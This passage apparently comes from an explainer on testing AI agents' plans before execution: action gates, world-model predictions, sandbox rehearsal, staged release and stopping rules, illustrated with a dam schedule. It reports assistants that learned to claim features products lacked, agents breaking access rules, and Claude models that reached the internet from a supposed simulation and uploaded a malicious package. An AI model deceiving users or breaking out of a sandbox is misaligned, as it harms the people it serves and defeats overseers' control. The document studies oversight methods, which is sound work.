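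SafePred did poorly in this comparison, catching only 37% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift and raising false alarms in 44% of safe ones. Its compliance rate on OS-Harm could still reach 99% because the agent there followed the rules in most tasks even without a guard, and SafePred could help it revise its actions. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a guard can recognize danger.

### Advice compared with a gate

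To examine what the predictions contribute, Zhao and colleagues ran four agents without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with a gate that every eligible action had to pass.

The agents did office tasks on a computer, such as making reservations, filing reports and publishing documents, and household tasks in a simulator. For the office tasks, the safety score measures how well an agent kept to the tools, data and recipients it was allowed to use. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

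| Agent | No prediction: safety / completion | Advice: safety / completion | Gate: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

On office tasks, the gate made all four agents safer, by 3 to 10 points. Advice made two of them slightly less safe. The gate's effect on completion ranged from no change for Gemini-3.7-Flash to a drop of more than 8 points for GLM-5.3-Flash.

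The gate did worse on household tasks. The share of tasks verifiably completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models, with the largest drop, from 28% to 21%, for GLM-5.3-Flash. On office tasks, the gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions, and on household tasks it used 3.2 times as many.

In these runs, each agent's own model also made the predictions. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the office tasks with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and a different model as the predictor. Using a separate predictor is a sensible precaution against shared errors, but here the gate raised safety by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 8 when Qwen3.5-27B made its own predictions.

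The results are mixed partly because the predictors missed many risky actions. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs and asked whether a given later action, up to six actions ahead on office tasks, would break a rule. Several models detected clearly fewer risky actions beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy can stay high despite these misses because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the dangerous ones.

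### High safety scores without foresight

The most revealing test reversed the predictions, so that the gate received a "safe" verdict for actions the model had predicted to be dangerous, and vice versa. If the gate depended on the predictions, this should have made the agents much less safe.

| Agent | Normal gate: safety / completion | Inverted gate: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 |
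| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 |

All three agents got a higher safety score with the wrong predictions. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so the inverted gate blocks most of what an agent tries to do, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A gate that blocked everything would score even better without predicting anything. A high safety score therefore can't show that foresight works, because blocking actions for no good reason produces the same score.

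Measuring completion as well exposes the inverted gate, but not a gate that is only somewhat too strict. It is fairer to compare a gate with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. Suppose an AI submits 100 schedules for the dam, 10 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 30, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Blocking 30 at random would stop 3 dangerous schedules on average, so the prediction accounts for the other 6. A check that blocks all 100 stops every dangerous schedule, but does no better than blocking 100 at random.

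Zhao and colleagues also replaced the reasons and advice that the agents received with irrelevant text. They left the model's verdict on each action in place, so this test shows less than the inversion does. For Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9, which suggests that the reasons and advice helped this agent finish its work more than they helped it stay safe. GLM-5.3-Flash reacted in the same way, but for Gemini-3.7-Flash both safety and completion fell.

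### Agents that ignore or misread a simulation

Even a perfect prediction is useless if the agent doesn't know how to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested this by giving agents an exact copy of their environment, where they could try an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes to solve a puzzle. The study covered nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5.

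Access to the copy lowered the average success rate of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points, raised it for two by 1 or 2 points, and made no difference to one. Since the copy was exact, prediction errors can't explain the losses. When the researchers forced the models to simulate before acting, performance dropped further.

Some models rarely used the copy. GPT-5 ran a simulation in only 21% of tasks, although its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89% with the copy. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in nearly every task, and its success rate fell by 8 points. Agents that did simulate often misread the result or kept making new plans without making progress. Success was lower in tasks with more simulations, perhaps because agents simulated more when tasks were hard.

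Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favored, looking for confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several candidates and comparing them. For the dam, that would mean simulating the AI's schedule, the manual rule and at least one other serious alternative.

The newer agents in Zhao and colleagues' study behaved similarly. When predictions were optional, they asked for one in 25% to 47% of office tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%. One agent asked about a compliance report it was about to file, and the model found no violation. The agent took this as approval and filed the report, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

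A gate can also approve an action it has already blocked. In a kitchen task, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised switching the strip off. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time, the model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the agent pour, although the strip was still on. A simple remedy is to keep a record of rejected actions and block them again unless something relevant has changed.

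### Showing people the outcome before they judge

Human judges have a different weakness. If they have to judge a plan by the AI's description, the AI can win approval by making the outcome sound better than it will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with AI shopping assistants. An assistant knows the prices and features of three products. A customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and must rely on the assistant to learn which products have it.

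Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the assistant on about 10,000 comparisons each. A language model played the customers. It talked to the assistants, decided what to buy and judged which of two assistants had served it better. It made this judgment straight after the decision for one version, but for the other it first saw a simulated outcome that revealed whether the product met its need.

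The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service right after their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
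| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, 1 for the cheapest suitable product, and between 0 and 1 for a more expensive suitable one. The assistant trained on immediate judgments had learned to claim features the products didn't have. The first ratings were almost the same, so the participants couldn't yet tell which assistant was misleading them.

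The simulation didn't have to be very good to help. In a related experiment without human participants, immediate judgments led to an average value of −0.71. Simulated outcomes raised it to 0.18 with a large model and to 0.12 with the small model behind the assistant itself. According to Liang and colleagues, the important thing is that the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making things sound better than they are.

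A town council could use the same idea by looking at the simulated river levels before it hears the AI's case for the schedule, provided the river model doesn't take that case as an input. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the judges used in training were not people, the simulated outcome was as simple as whether a television has 8K resolution, and the aim was to train an assistant rather than approve a plan. Seeing the outcome first also doesn't help if the simulation is misleading, as with the jammed river gauge.

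### Rehearsing in a sandbox

In software, an agent can often try an action instead of predicting its effects. It can do this in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where its actions don't affect the original. Zhao and colleagues tested a gate that ran each proposed action in a sandbox and checked the result, rather than a prediction, against the rules.

Giving Gemini-3.7-Flash the exact result of each action raised its safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion slightly. For the other two agents, safety was about the same as with ordinary predictions, at 84.7 for Qwen3.5-27B and 73.8 for GLM-5.3-Flash. All three still broke rules, because the exact result of one action doesn't show what the agent will do next. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. The first two steps look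 harmless in a sandbox.

Rehearsing the whole plan would catch this, as long as the agent does the same thing afterwards. But a sandbox usually leaves out other people, so nobody answers an email or disputes a payment. The real system may also change between the rehearsal and the action, for example because a colleague edits the same file.

The sandbox must also be isolated from real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Telling an AI that it is in a simulation does not isolate it, so engineers have to test the barrier before the rehearsal.

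At the dam, the operator can test the control software with the gate motors disconnected. This would reveal that the software reads releases in cubic metres per second when the schedule gives them in cubic metres per day. It wouldn't reveal anything about the river, because there is no copy of the river to test on.

### Releasing a plan in stages

Once a plan has passed, the operator can start with a version limited enough that they can recover using the manual rule if the forecast is wrong.

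Suppose the operator prepares for the four-day storm from the spillway example. Without the spillway, the lake can absorb that storm only if it holds 72 million cubic metres or less when the storm begins. With two days' warning, the operator can lower the lake by 6 million, so it can reach 72 million in time from any level up to 78 million. For the first month, the operator could follow the AI's schedule but cap the lake at 75 million, which leaves 3 million to spare.

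If the month goes well, they could raise the cap, but they would need to justify each increase separately. Above 78 million, two days' warning is enough only if the spillway helps. Success at 75 million wouldn't test the spillway, which stays dry below 90 million.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad plan, but it can't show that a disaster is rare. After three months without a flood, the monthly risk of one could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The operator can, however, test within a few weeks whether the model's everyday predictions are right.

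### Comparing the forecast with what happens

Comparing the model's prediction directly with the lake's actual volume can mix up errors in the weather forecast with errors in the model. Suppose the model predicted 62 million cubic metres for day 5, and the lake holds 65 million. To separate the two kinds of error, the operator reruns the model with the actual rainfall and gate releases. If it now predicts 64.8 million, the extra rain explains nearly all of the difference. If it predicts 62.4 million, the remaining 2.6 million cubic metres came from something the model leaves out, perhaps melting snow.

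The operator then needs to know how large a gap should stop the schedule. DreamGuard's method for setting thresholds works here too. The operator takes $n$ past months that nobody used to build the model and in which it was adequate, and writes down the largest gap in each. They sort these gaps from small to large and use number $k$ in the list as the limit:

$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 months and a rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th gap is 1.8 million cubic metres, the schedule stops whenever the gap exceeds 1.8 million, and the 2.6 million in the example would stop it.

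This keeps false alarms to about 5% of months, or about a 46% chance of at least one in a year, provided that the coming months are like the past ones. DreamGuard's results on AgentDojo show what can happen when they are not. False alarms at this rate are tolerable at the dam because falling back on the manual rule costs at most the $50,000 a month that the AI's schedule adds in electricity. If stopping were itself dangerous, as it would be halfway through surgery, the limit would have to be set much more carefully.

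### Stopping in time

A gap between the forecast and the lake can appear too late. In the earlier spillway example, the lake gave the first sign of trouble on the first day of the storm, when the operator could no longer prevent a flood. Some stopping rules therefore have to respond to conditions that come before the danger. The AI's schedule could end when

- the lake rises above the current cap
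- forecasters expect rain on snow above the lake
- the river gauge disagrees with the amount of water leaving the dam
- the forecast shows a storm larger than the one the operator prepared for.

Each rule needs a definite action, which at the dam is a return to the manual rule. Freezing the gates in their current position could be worse than continuing. The operator should write the rules down before the schedule starts, because people are tempted to explain away an alarm when everything else seems to be going well. The AI should not be able to change the rules. If an alarm leads the modeller to change the model, the old approval no longer counts and the schedule has to pass the check again.

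At the end of the month, the operator can also test the schedules that the check rejected by running each one through the model with the rain that actually fell. One month without storms proves little, because most dangerous schedules would cause no overflow in it. But if a rejected schedule would have overflowed the lake, the check was right to reject it. If hundreds of rejected schedules would have caused no trouble over years of varied storms, the check is probably too strict. The results depend on the model's accuracy, so they are most reliable for schedules that keep the lake at levels the records cover well.
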